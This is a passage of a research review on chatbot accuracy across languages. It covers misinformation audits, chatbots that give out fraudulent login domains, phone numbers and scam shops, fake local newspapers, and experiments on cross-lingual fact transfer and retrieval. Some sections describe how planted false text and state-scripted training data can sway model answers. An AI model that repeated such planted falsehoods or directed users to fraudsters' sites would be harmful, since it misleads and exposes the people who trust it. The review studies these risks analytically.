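On ordinary questions, language mattered about as much as the state whose rules the user asked about. On contested political claims, the topic or the wording mattered more than language. The clearest language differences on false claims involved Mandarin and Russian, in which text is abundant but governments control much of the press. In Spanish, which has many independent sources, the models rejected false claims almost as often as in English. This pattern suggests that media control explains the differences found so far better than scarcity of text does, though it rests on only a few languages.

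Most of the audits asked each question once. When Alyukov and colleagues repeated their questions, the verdict on a false claim changed in 3% to 4% of comparisons for ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok, but in 17% for Gemini. Such variation largely averages out over hundreds of answers, but not over the 20 answers behind a single chatbot's rate in one language, or the seven behind each single-language percentage that Samokhodskyi reports for Alice and DeepSeek.

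Testing only a few claims is a bigger problem than running an audit only once. In Lin and Blachez's audit, each of the ten false claims accounts for 22 of the 220 answers in a language. One claim that fooled every chatbot in Mandarin and none in English would by itself create a 10-point gap, more than the 9 points they found. Even if the answers were independent, an audit would need about 390 in each language for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 24% and 33%. Asking about the same ten claims again would not solve this, because the results would still depend on which claims were chosen.

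None of the audits that tested the same false claims in several languages included a language with very little digital text, such as Hausa or Yoruba. Spanish, Mandarin and Russian have more digital text than most languages other than English. So the results don't show what a chatbot would tell someone who asks in Hausa about a rumour that no English-language newspaper has mentioned.

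## Impersonation: fake sites, false contacts and borrowed identities

A chatbot can harm users by giving them a fraudster's website as their bank's or a fraudster's phone number as the land registrar's, even if it repeats no false story. It can also treat a fake local newspaper as a real one. And fraudsters can use language models to pose as local people or officials in messages.

### Login pages

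In 2025, the security company Netcraft asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, without web browsing, where to log in to 50 brands in industries such as finance, retail and utilities. According to Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, the answers contained 97 different domains (the registered part of a web address, such as example.org). The right brand owned 64 of them, 28 were unregistered or inactive, and 5 belonged to unrelated but legitimate businesses.

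Netcraft concludes that more than one in three users could land on a site the brand doesn't own. Its numbers don't support this, because Netcraft counted each domain once, however often the models gave it. If a model gave a bank's true address in 99 answers and a wrong one in the hundredth, half the domains but only 1% of the answers would be wrong. None of the 33 wrong domains was being used for fraud, and users would be in danger only if someone registered the empty ones.

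In June 2026, Netcraft tested four assistants that search the web (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity) on the login pages of large banks and shops. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports that 1.7% of the 2,905 answers, about 49, contained links to live sites that attackers controlled. The first link in one Copilot answer led to a copy of Wells Fargo's login page. Answers contained seven links on average, so many users given these answers could still have picked a safe link. The 1.7% cannot be compared with the 34% from 2025, which counted domains instead of answers.

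Netcraft sells a service that removes fraudulent sites, and the academic work that could check its results is only partly relevant. *Unsafe LLM-Based Search* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found that seven AI search engines returned malicious links even for harmless queries. Its data came from collections of known threats, so it is a poor guide to how often ordinary users see such links. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that under 0.4% of the 125,555 domains returned by AI and ordinary search engines were malicious. AI search did not necessarily reduce the risk, and different engines often returned the same malicious sites for the same query. Neither study focused on official addresses.

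### Phone numbers

In *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, the marketing agency Seer Interactive tested seven AI tools on 178 questions about companies' phone numbers. The tools gave a number 91% of the time, and 64% of those numbers matched the company's own customer-service page. Many of the others may still have been genuine, since large companies often have several numbers.

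When a tool cited a page, the number appeared on that page 93% of the time, so the tools had mostly copied numbers rather than invented them. But 59% of the cited sources belonged to third parties, whose numbers may be out of date or come from fraudsters. Like Netcraft's second test, this suggests that bad pages are now a bigger problem than invented details for tools that search the web.

Fake phone numbers have reached the public. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that chatbots including ChatGPT and Gemini sent people to fake call centres for airlines, travel platforms and banks. Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray* describes a customer of Swiggy, an Indian delivery company, who searched for its helpline and reached a fraudster who asked for money.

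Swiggy has no customer helpline and warns about fake ones on its website. Tech Edition (2025) found that Google's AI Mode still listed phone numbers as contact options for the company. Swiggy is well known in India and the answer is on its website, so thin coverage probably isn't the cause. Perhaps a question that assumes a helpline exists is enough to make AI Mode give a number.

Some wrong phone numbers belong to real services in another country, so giving them is substitution rather than impersonation. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* describes a 2025 study of how 29 chatbots, mostly mental-health apps, responded to messages from a simulated suicidal user. Most gave American emergency numbers. Scienceline reports that 18 of the 23 chatbots that recommended emergency care initially gave numbers for the wrong place. *Between Help and Harm*, a study conducted outside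 the United States, also found that models commonly gave American crisis contacts.

Even after the Wroclaw researchers told the chatbots where the user was, only just over half gave the right number. Wrong assumptions about the user's country therefore explain only some of the errors. The other chatbots may have lacked the local number, or their developers may not have designed them to give one.

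### Small institutions compared with famous ones

If thin coverage causes these errors, chatbots should do worse on a regional bank than on a global one. Netcraft's 2025 report states that they did worse on credit unions and regional banks, but gives no figures. Netcraft's 2026 test covered only very large companies.

In September 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiters, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from 151 brands. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Perplexity included a risky site in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Of the answers with a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned against it.

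*ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) reports that risky sites came up about half as often for famous brands as for smaller ones. They appeared in about 9% of all 6,795 answers, but in 16% of answers to questions about regional sites and international delivery. The chatbots sometimes invented regional shops for brands that had none.

These results fit the idea that thin coverage makes impersonation easier, but they probably overstate the danger. Podqi counted abandoned domains and sellers of suspected counterfeits as risky, along with shops posing as the brand. Only about 5% of all answers recommended a risky site. The rate also fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds in the same month, so any single figure may soon be out of date. Podqi did not follow real shoppers, so it is unknown how many would have lost money.

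Mashood and Nabeel (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?*, asked four Gemini and Claude models to list exactly 50 domains for each of 36 brands that fraudsters often imitate. Working from memory, several models made no mistakes on Adobe and Amazon, but the average accuracy for TikTok was 46%. The researchers attribute the low scores to brands having few public domains. However, a model has to invent some of the 50 if the brand owns fewer than that, and TikTok is well known, so the test is weak evidence of how models treat institutions that few people write about.

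Well-known brands also attract fraud, and both Netcraft reports include a fake Wells Fargo page. A chatbot is less likely to answer correctly about an obscure brand, but it may also find fewer fake pages. Smaller brands did worse overall in Podqi's test. It is an open question whether the same is true of town halls, clinics and registries.

It is well established that chatbots sometimes send people to fake sites and phone numbers. It is plausible that they do so more often when asked about small institutions, and one commercial test supports this. Whether the risk is higher for people who ask in low-resource languages is untested, because none of these studies compared the same institutions across languages.

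### Asking a chatbot whether a site is genuine

A cautious user might ask a chatbot to check a web address before trusting it. Mashood and Nabeel tested four models on this task by asking whether particular domains belonged to a brand. Some of the domains did, and most of the others were look-alikes. The models answered either from memory or with access to WHOIS, a public record of who registered a domain. The table shows three of the four models.

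| Model | Genuine domains accepted, memory (%) | Other domains rejected, memory (%) | Genuine domains accepted, WHOIS (%) | Other domains rejected, WHOIS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11 | 99.5 | 79 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 100 | 67 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26 | 96 | 76 | 99.6 |

Answering from memory, the models rejected nearly every fake domain, but they also rejected most of the genuine ones. If half of the domains a user asks about are fake, a "no" from Claude Sonnet 4.5 raises the chance that a domain is fake only from 50% to 53%. A "yes" raises the chance that it is genuine from 50% to 96%, but the model seldom gives one. The test was harder than ordinary use because many brands own spare domains that they bought only to keep them from fraudsters.

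These were some of the world's best-known brands. A model's training data would contain even less about the registry in Odanla, and users would soon stop trusting an assistant that calls almost everything fake. Other assistants make the opposite mistake. Consumer NZ's *Google's AI told me a scam email was legit* describes a New Zealand case in which an AI tool said a fraudulent email was genuine. *ClaimMirage* (2026), which covers 64 brands and five models, found that claims in a domain's name could make a model more or less likely to treat the domain as suspicious, although they didn't prove who owned it.

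### Newspapers that do not exist

In June 2024, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 19 false stories from a network of 167 websites posing as local news outlets (Sadeghi, 2024, *Top 10 Generative AI Models Mimic Russian Disinformation Claims*). NewsGuard linked the network to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff living in Moscow. Some of the sites used the names of newspapers that had closed, such as *The Houston Post*.

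NewsGuard used a neutral, a leading and a malign prompt for each story, which gave 570 answers.

| Answer | Number | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false story as fact | 152 | 27 |
| Repeated it with a caution | 29 | 5 |
| Debunked it | 245 | 43 |
| Declined to answer | 144 | 25 |

The headline rate of 32% combines the first two rows. It includes malign prompts, so it does not show how often honest questions got a false answer. It also measures how often chatbots repeated the stories, not how often they treated the fake newspapers as credible. The evidence for the latter is limited to examples, such as a chatbot that said one fake Chicago site had "a reputation for accuracy".

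Posing as local newspapers may not have made much difference to how often AI models repeated the false claims. A month later, NewsGuard's *Top AI models collectively repeat misinformation 30% of the time* (2024) reported nearly the same rate for false claims in the news generally, though the comparison is loose because the two sets of claims differed. The earlier audit also didn't test places with little news coverage, since the fake papers claimed to be from places such as Boston, Chicago and Houston, which have plenty of real journalism.

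Chatbots have also had trouble identifying the publishers of real news articles. Fortune (2025) reports that researchers at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. More than 60% of the answers were wrong, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. The study did not include fake publishers, but a tool that cannot identify who published a text is less likely to detect that the publisher is fake.

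Later audits mostly cover false claims from many sources. Euronews (2025) reports rates as high as 57%, for Inflection's Pi, in NewsGuard's 2025 test, but those figures do not isolate fake local papers. The Demos study is more relevant because some answers endorsed the claims of a fake human-rights group that also appeared in the 2024 audit. Chatbots have therefore accepted borrowed identities in the past, at least in English. It is plausible that they still accept fake local papers, and do so more often in places with few real ones, but these audits do not test either possibility.

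### Fluent messages with false local details

Clumsy language has long helped people recognise fraud. A foreign fraudster writing to people in Odanla would once have had to find a Yoruba speaker or rely on poor machine translation, and the translation might have given him away. As models write better Yoruba, readers lose that warning.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one in five messages claiming to come from the Odanla registry is fraudulent, and that obvious language errors appear in 80% of the fraudulent messages and 10% of the genuine ones. A message without these errors then has about a 5% chance of being fraudulent. If better models reduce the share of fraudulent messages with errors to 10%, that chance rises to 20%, and good Yoruba no longer helps readers tell genuine messages from fraudulent ones.

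The loss would be greatest in languages that machines used to write badly. In English, many fraudsters could already write well, or find someone who could. Better models might therefore make fraud in Yoruba as convincing as fraud in English, but no more convincing.

Thin factual coverage also hinders fraudsters. A model that writes perfect Yoruba may still give the wrong registrar's name or the Lagos fee instead of the local one, as N-ATLaS's fluency without factual recall suggests. A resident could spot the mistake, but a relative in London might not, and her own assistant may lack the same fact. If she and the fraudster use the same model, her assistant might even rate the false name as plausible, because the model tends to generate that name.

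The assistant can still help without knowing anything about Odanla. Pressure to pay immediately into a private account is suspicious anywhere, and a fluent assistant can explain this in Yoruba to someone who would struggle with a warning in English. Better language skills could protect people as well as expose them, and argument cannot settle which effect is larger.

The tests of addresses, phone numbers and news sources don't measure how fluent models affect fraud in smaller languages. Police or bank records could help if they included the language of each fraudulent message and covered the years before and after models became fluent in it. A rise in total fraud would not be enough evidence, because fraud can grow for other reasons and reporting habits change.

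### A fair comparison between languages

None of these studies compares impersonation across languages while holding other factors equal. For fake sites and phone numbers, researchers could adapt the substitution test that compares equally obscure German and Nigerian officials. They would ask a chatbot for the web addresses and phone numbers of public offices that each have one genuine website, and count fraudsters' details separately from other wrong answers. Counting the fake pages that already exist for each office would help show how much of any difference comes from the chatbot's weakness and how much from criminals targeting some offices more than others.

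Such a test would have to be large, because malicious links are rare. If they appeared in 1.7% of answers in one language and 3.4% in the other, researchers would need about 1,350 answers in each language for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The questions would also need to cover many offices rather than a few.

An experiment with volunteers is needed to test whether thin local knowledge makes impersonation through fraudulent messages easier. Researchers could show Yoruba and English speakers genuine notices from local offices and fake ones, varying only whether the language is fluent and whether the local details are right. Half of the volunteers would have access to a chatbot. If fluent notices with false details fooled more Yoruba speakers than English speakers, and the chatbot helped the Yoruba speakers less, that would be direct evidence that it does. If residents caught the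 false details anyway, the missing facts would matter mainly to people who live elsewhere.

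## Training experiments: what helps facts reach other languages

A resident of Odanla is harder to fool with a forged notice if she can get the real registration fee from a chatbot in Yoruba. If the chatbot can't give her the fee, how developers could fix that depends on the cause. The model may never have learned the fee, may have stored it but be unable to recall it in any language, or may recall it in English but fail to give it in Yoruba.

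### Facts from a single edition of Wikipedia

*ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) measures how well facts transfer between languages. Its questions come from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages, such as a German article about the actor who dubs Brad Pitt. Gemini drafted a question from the start of each article. Annotators discarded questions about general knowledge and added context that foreign readers would need, so a Hebrew question about "Survivor" became one about the Israeli version of the show. After translation and checking, the dataset had 384 questions, each in all 12 languages.

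Models answer from memory and receive two scores:

Overall success = B / N  
Transfer score = B / S

- N is the number of pairs of a question and a language.
- S is the number of those pairs whose question the model answers correctly in its source language, the language of the original article.
- B is the number of pairs answered correctly in both the source language and the other language.

If a model gets the source version right for 60 of 100 pairs and both versions right for 39, its overall success is 39% and its transfer score is 65%.

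Gemini 2.0 Pro had the highest overall success of the eight models in the original test, 41.6%, with a transfer score of 65.0%. In an April article also titled *ECLeKTic*, Goldman and Shaham (2025) reported overall success of 52.6% and a transfer score of 77.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Naming the source language in the prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's overall success from 34.5% to 41.4%, and giving the article's title raised it to 47.4%. With the source text in the prompt, success reached 94.3%. The model could therefore read across languages easily, and most of its errors were failures to recall the fact.

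The test assumes that a topic without a Wikipedia article in a language is hardly mentioned in that language. If Japanese film fans write about the German actor outside Wikipedia, a model may have learned the fact directly in Japanese, in which case its score overstates transfer. None of the 12 languages is native to sub-Saharan Africa.

Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, found a flaw in the transfer score. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, whether in German or Japanese. It is equally accurate in both languages, but it will get only half of the questions it answered correctly in German right in Japanese, for a transfer score of 50%. A model that is always right scores 100%. A model can therefore raise its score just by becoming more reliable in the source language.

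Their alternative is to ask each question ten times in each language and fit a line, t = ms, where s and t are the shares of correct answers in the source and target languages. The slope m measures transfer. OpenAI's open-weight models with 20 billion and 120 billion weights had transfer scores of 53.5% and 61%, but both had a slope of about 0.82. So the larger model had learned more facts but was no better at transferring them between languages.

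Bajpai and colleagues tested 20 models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Newer models transferred mathematics and exam questions much better than older ones, but the researchers describe progress on ECLeKTic as stalled. The average slope on ECLeKTic was 0.79 between languages with the same script and 0.62 between languages with different scripts. These slopes have wide margins of error, so the test could have missed modest progress.

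At least part of Gemini's improvement in transfer appears to be real. Dividing overall success by the transfer score gives the share of questions a model answers correctly in the source language. That share rose only from 64% to 68% between Gemini 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro, too little to easily explain the 12-point rise in the transfer score. Thinking, in which a model generates intermediate text before it answers, may account for some of the rise, since Bajpai and colleagues found that it improves transfer.

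Chance variation also makes the gap look wider than it is. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) traces part of the gap to answers that change between attempts, and narrows the gap by combining several responses. In the best setting, this raised GPT-5's ECLeKTic score for transfer from high-resource to low-resource languages from 45.3% to 50.9%.

### A model that never saw the names in Persian

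Researchers who control a model's training text know what it contains. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (September 2026), Oji, Braun and colleagues took an English model with 572 million weights and trained it further on Persian web text, after removing every Persian sentence that named any of 437 chosen people, places and other entities. If the model could then state a fact about one of these entities in Persian, it had either transferred the fact from English or guessed.

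The test had 500 facts, each with one correct answer and four plausible wrong ones. Here the transfer score is the model's accuracy in Persian on the facts it answered correctly in English.

| Training after English | Correct in Persian (%) | Transfer score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 27.5 |
| Persian text without the chosen entities | 32.4 | 39.9 |
| Persian text with a similar amount removed at random | 47.2 | 61.6 |
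| All the Persian text | 46.6 | 59.7 |

The 39.9% is 103 of 258 facts, and many were lucky guesses, since the model with no Persian training scored 27.5%. If guessing succeeded at that rate on the facts that did not transfer, only about 17% of the facts transferred. The true share may be higher, since some of the correct English answers were guesses too.

Transfer depended on how often the English text mentioned an entity. Accuracy was close to guessing for entities with fewer than 1,000 mentions. For those with one million to ten million, it was 51%, compared with 82% for the model also trained on Persian text about them, so even very frequent English mentions did not replace Persian text. If larger models behave similarly, a translation counts as much less than a full extra mention of a fact, and the minimum error rate from the theory of rare facts is closer to the one calculated for each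 language separately.

Facts rooted in the Persian-speaking world had a transfer score of 25.0%, compared with 41.5% for general facts. That comparison is weak, because the 25.0% is six facts out of 24. The model's accuracy on the Persian-related facts in English is more informative. It was 21.1%, about what random choice among five options would give, so the model had almost no English knowledge of these people and places to transfer.

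The experiment establishes cause unusually well, but its model is very small by current standards, and Persian shares no letters with English. The transfer rate could therefore be much higher in a large commercial model.

### Where an answer goes wrong inside a model

A language model processes a question in a stack of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, used a tool that converts the activations at each layer into the words they would produce if the model stopped there. They studied LLaMA2-7B in 12 languages and the smaller BLOOM-560M in seven. In LLaMA2, recall went through three stages:

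1. From about layer 9, the activations reflect the relation in the question, such as "capital of".
2. Between layers 12 and 28, the answer emerges in a form that the languages largely share. In LLaMA2 it mostly appears as English words.
3. From layer 28, the model converts the answer into the language of the question.

When the researchers asked LLaMA2 for the capital of Canada in Chinese, "Ottawa" appeared in the middle layers, but the model replaced it in the final answer with the Chinese word for Toronto, a bigger city. Across the questions the model got right in English but wrong in another language, the correct answer typically ranked high in the middle layers until a wrong one overtook it near the end.

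*Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies another fault, earlier in the model's processing. A question in another language may not sufficiently engage the mechanism the model uses to recall facts in English, so the right answer may not emerge strongly enough for the model to convert it into the language of the question. Both faults would be language effects, but only the earlier one would leave the middle layers without a clear answer.

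### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

Some facts are hard to recall in any language. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as stored if the model can usually supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it, typically about 100 words. They count it as known if the model can usually answer four separate questions without that passage. Two of the questions follow the original direction ("Where did Oasis play their first show?") and two reverse it ("Which band played its first show at the Boardwalk?").

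Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% without thinking and 11% to 12% with thinking. The definitions exaggerate the gap between storage and recall, because a fact counts as stored after one success on either of two tasks but as known only after success on all four questions. But even on questions in the original direction alone, GPT-5 recalled only 82.9% of the facts it had stored.

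The main difficulty with rare facts was recalling them. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. It directly recalled 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-viewed pages and 84.6% of those from the most-viewed. Thinking helped more with the rare facts, although it takes extra computing time.

This complicates Afolabi and colleagues' conclusion about Nigerian statistics. A model that misses a birth rate in every language may still have stored it, so their knowledge effect could include some failures of recall. Showing models the paragraph that precedes each figure in the official survey would help distinguish missing knowledge from failed recall. The facts from Wikipedia can't settle the question, because even an unpopular Wikipedia page is probably better represented in training data than a table in a PDF report. Even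 so, the model most likely never learned the name of Odanla's registrar, which appears in one notice.

### More text in the language

The direct remedy for a missing fact is to train on text that states it. In the Persian experiment, restoring the sentences about the chosen entities raised accuracy in Persian from 32.4% to 46.6%. Removing a similar amount of unrelated text made no clear difference, so the subject of the text mattered more than the amount. English accuracy fell slightly after the full Persian training, from 55.2% to 52.6%, a drop of 13 facts. That training included some English text to limit forgetting.

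Mentions help only if they contain information. When Oji and colleagues replaced the removed sentences with neutral ones that only repeated the names, accuracy in Persian fell to 28.0%, lower than with no mentions. Filling the web with pages that name Odanla's offices but say little about them could therefore reduce accuracy.

Models built for one language other than English suggest what plentiful text can achieve. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) gave 30 open-weight models (7 to 70 billion weights) the same 3,300 four-option quiz questions in six European languages.

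| Model | Main language | Correct in that language (%) | Correct in English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaperon-8B | French | 49 | 44 |
| Lucie-7B | French | 47 | 45 |
| LLaMmlein 7B | German | 46 | 43 |
| Minerva-7B | Italian | 44 | 45 |

All four did about as well in their main language as in English, or better. The German and Italian results are more convincing than the French ones, which probably make the specialised models look better than they are. The quiz collection is much larger in French, so many questions may have been written for French players, and even Llama 3.1 70B did better in French (66%) than in English (63%).

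Specialisation did not produce the best scores, however. Salamandra-7B, a model of similar size trained on many languages, scored 55% in German and 57% in Italian. Equal scores in two languages can simply mean that a model is mediocre in both. French, German and Italian also have far more text than Yoruba, and there was no clear sign that adapting Llama 3 8B to Nigerian languages taught it Nigerian facts.

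### Translated text and training for consistent answers

Developers could instead try to make better use of facts a model already has in English. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this on two models with 7 billion weights each. OLMo 2 learned mostly from English text, while Qwen 2.5 learned from a more multilingual mix. The 12 training languages ranged from English and Chinese to Bengali and Swahili.

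One method was to train the models further on 235.5 million tokens of translated text, mostly from TED talks. Each document placed translations of the same passage one after another. Accuracy then fell by 7.5 points for OLMo and 8.8 for Qwen on KLAR, a test in which models write short factual answers, in the languages that the test and the training had in common. OLMo did become slightly more consistent across languages.

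Translation could still be a remedy despite this failure. Talks seldom include the kind of fact being tested, so training on them could connect languages without supplying the missing facts. Translating pages that contain those facts would be closer to restoring the Persian sentences.

The other methods used about 56,000 multiple-choice questions with parallel versions in all 12 languages:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the correct answer in each language separately.
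- DCO brings the probabilities of the answers closer together across translations of a question.
- CM-Align uses the model's English behaviour as the standard for other languages.
- GRPO has the model answer in all 12 languages and reinforces the sets of answers that earn the most points.

The points for one GRPO set are

R = Σ r + b

For each language, r is 1 for the correct option, 0 for a wrong option and −0.5 for an answer that matches no option. The bonus b is 1 if all 12 answers are correct and 0 otherwise. A set with 11 correct answers and one wrong option scores 11 points, and a perfect set scores 13, so correcting the last wrong option adds twice as many points as correcting any other.

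The next table shows changes in percentage points, with the original scores in the top row. The exam column covers Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili, the languages that von Rad and colleagues class as low-resource.

| Method | OLMo: written answers | Qwen: written answers | Qwen: facts correct in all 12 languages | Qwen: harder exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score (%) | 24.6 | 47.7 | 5.3 | 50.1 |
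| Supervised fine-tuning | +1.3 | +2.8 | +3.4 | −2.9 |
| DCO | +6.3 | −0.6 | +6.5 | −0.5 |
| CM-Align | +11.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | −3.2 |
| GRPO | +8.4 | +9.4 | +2.4 | −2.1 |

CM-Align worked best for written answers in the English-centred model, and GRPO worked best in the multilingual one. Greater consistency did not guarantee better written answers. DCO more than doubled the share of facts that Qwen got right in every language, but only to one in eight, and it did not improve Qwen's written answers.

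These methods did little to help the weakest languages catch up. On the multiple-choice test, only DCO narrowed the gap between Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili and the other nine languages in both models. The written test includes none of those three, so the large gains on it don't show whether the methods helped in those languages.

### Adjusting activations as the model answers

If a model reaches the right answer internally but fails to output it, changing its activations may help without further training. Wang and colleagues replaced the last layers of LLaMA2-7B with a linear calculation fitted to questions the model already answered correctly. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in LLaMA2-7B and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM-560M. Translating the question into English and the answer back gave LLaMA2 an accuracy of only 53.9%. The test included the questions used for fitting, so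 the results may understate how often the method turns correct answers into wrong ones.

Lu and colleagues targeted both faults they had found, and report that two adjustments together raised accuracy by over 35 percent in the weakest language.

The most extensive test of this approach, *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, September 2026), asked eight models with 3 to 70 billion weights whether 1,500 claims were true. Half the claims were false because a wrong name or term had replaced the right one. Each claim appeared in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. The scores are AUROC, as for the detectors of invented answers, but on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

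The average was 0.870 in English and 0.823 in the other languages. A simple classifier trained to read the truth of a claim from the model's activations scored 0.935 in English and 0.910 elsewhere. So a little over half of the gap between the averages came from weaker information inside the model, and the rest from the model failing to use information it had.

Their correction, RoSh, addresses the part that the model has but does not use. They fed 750 claims to a model in English and, for example, in Arabic, then calculated the shift and rotation that best move the Arabic activations onto the English ones:

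h′ = (h − μ_A)R + μ_E

Here h is the activation for an Arabic claim, μ_A and μ_E are the average Arabic and English activations, R is the rotation and h′ is the corrected activation. The researchers applied this correction at up to three layers and tested it on the other 750 claims.

| Model | English | Other languages before | Other languages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.857 | 0.740 | 0.829 |
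| Mistral 7B | 0.834 | 0.704 | 0.809 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.860 | 0.833 | 0.844 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.879 | 0.865 | 0.883 |
| Average of all eight | 0.870 | 0.823 | 0.859 |

RoSh closed 75% of the gap on average, and Llama 3B's score in Arabic rose from 0.523, near chance, to 0.841. But the gap was already small for the large models, and average accuracy outside English rose only from 72.7% to 75.7%. The researchers also used the correct verdicts to choose which layers to adjust for the other languages but did no such tuning for English, so some of the improvement may come from using the model better in general rather than from removing a penalty on other languages.

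RoSh does not change English answers, because it runs only for other languages, and the largest loss in any of the 56 combinations of model and language was 0.005. It needs matched claims in both languages and access to the model's activations, so outsiders cannot apply it to a closed commercial chatbot. The main test allowed only one-word verdicts, but on KLAR, where models write short answers, RoSh raised the accuracy of three models with 8 billion weights by an average of 5.6 points.

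### What no alignment can supply

RoSh and consistency training can help a Yoruba speaker who asks about British visa rules, which a model probably knows well in English. They cannot give her the name of Odanla's registrar if the model has never learned it in any language. Rotating activations does not add facts, and a model that is wrong in English can become consistently wrong in 12 languages. Thinking has a similar limit. Calderon and colleagues found that, in models designed to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly, compared with only 5% to 20% of those it had not stored.

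When a model lacks a fact in every language, developers can add the fact or have the model look it up or abstain. Training a model to abstain would mean rewarding "I don't know" over a wrong answer, as scoring rules that penalise errors do. The GRPO rule that von Rad and colleagues used in their test does the opposite, because "I don't know" matches none of the options and loses half a point, while a wrong option loses nothing. Training a model to answer consistently could therefore teach it to guess in more languages.

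Suppose, as an invented example, that a model answers 20 of 100 questions about Odanla correctly and 80 falsely. If abstention training stops 60 of the false answers and 5 of the correct ones, users get 20 falsehoods instead of 80, but only 15 correct answers instead of 20. The actual numbers would depend on how well the model can tell when it lacks a fact. That ability may need separate training in Yoruba, since the detectors that Datta and colleagues trained only on English did barely better than chance in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. A model that abstains too early would also withhold facts it could have recovered by thinking.

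### Whether a repaired model resists false text

Von Rad, Wang, Ahmad and their colleagues measured accuracy and consistency after their fixes, but not resistance to manipulation. RoSh's true-or-false test comes closest to measuring it, because a user might ask a chatbot to check a rumour. But the models judged the claims without reading a persuasive page that argued for a false one.

Better transfer between languages could make a model harder or easier to manipulate. It might give the model a stronger prior in Yoruba, and Du and colleagues found that small models were somewhat harder to sway about familiar entities. It might also spread planted falsehoods, just as training on state-scripted Chinese news shifted a model's answers in English. Researchers could help settle this by running Zhao and colleagues' false-text test on the same model before and after training that improves transfer.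 They would need to compare only facts the model recalls correctly both times, because newly recalled facts may be the easiest to overturn.

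## Retrieval experiments: what looking up sources does and does not fix

A model that never learned the name of Odanla's registrar can still give it if search software finds the government notice and passes it to the model. A model seems to need many mentions of a fact to learn it in training, but retrieval can work from a single page. That page could also be a fraudster's, so retrieval protects users only if it finds good pages and the model uses them well.

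For a question in Yoruba, retrieval involves six steps, and each can fail in its own way:

1. The software forms a query. A resident may ask about her "land paper" when the official notice calls it a certificate of occupancy, or a translation program may garble the registrar's name.
2. The software chooses which languages to search. A search in Yoruba alone misses a notice in English.
3. The search engine ranks the documents. If the model reads only the top five, it never sees a notice in sixth place.
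4. The model reads the documents. It may misunderstand a page in a language it handles poorly.
5. The model settles conflicts between documents. It may favour a page for its language rather than its reliability.
6. The model writes the answer. It may leave out a deadline or state a doubtful claim as certain.

*Where Does Retrieval Fail?* (2026), a study of farm advice in a low-resource language, treats the mismatch between everyday and official wording as an established problem that also affects medical searches. The audit of American election rules found incomplete answers even with web search on, especially in Spanish.

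### Why obscure subjects gain most

An early English-only experiment showed both the benefit and the danger of looking things up. For *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Asai and colleagues wrote roughly 14,000 questions, such as who directed a given film. They measured the popularity of each question's subject by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. Models answered from memory, then again after reading one paragraph retrieved from Wikipedia.

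On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, the best GPT-3 model got 19% right without retrieved text. A far smaller model, with 2.7 billion parameters, scored higher when it was given retrieved text.

Across all questions, retrieval raised GPT-3's accuracy from 34% to 41%. It corrected 17% of the answers but turned another 10% from right to wrong. The retrieved paragraph contained the correct answer for 88% of the questions that retrieval corrected, but for only 14% of those it made wrong. The questions it made wrong were mostly about popular subjects, which GPT-3 could already handle without retrieval. When Mallen and colleagues used retrieval only for less popular subjects, the best combination of methods reached 46.5%, about 5 points higher than any single method applied to all questions.

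GPT-3 is obsolete, and a current model might be better at ignoring an irrelevant paragraph. The experiment also favored retrieval because every subject had a Wikipedia page, while Odanla's registrar has none.

### Searching in one language or several

The most direct comparison of search policies is *Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive Task* (Ranaldi, Haddow and Birch, 2025). It used three multilingual question sets and searched different editions of Wikipedia. The table shows GPT-4o's approximate average accuracy.

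| What GPT-4o received | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so it answered from memory | 36 |
| English articles, found by translating the question | 44 |
| Articles in the language of the question | 45 |
| Articles in any language | 50 |
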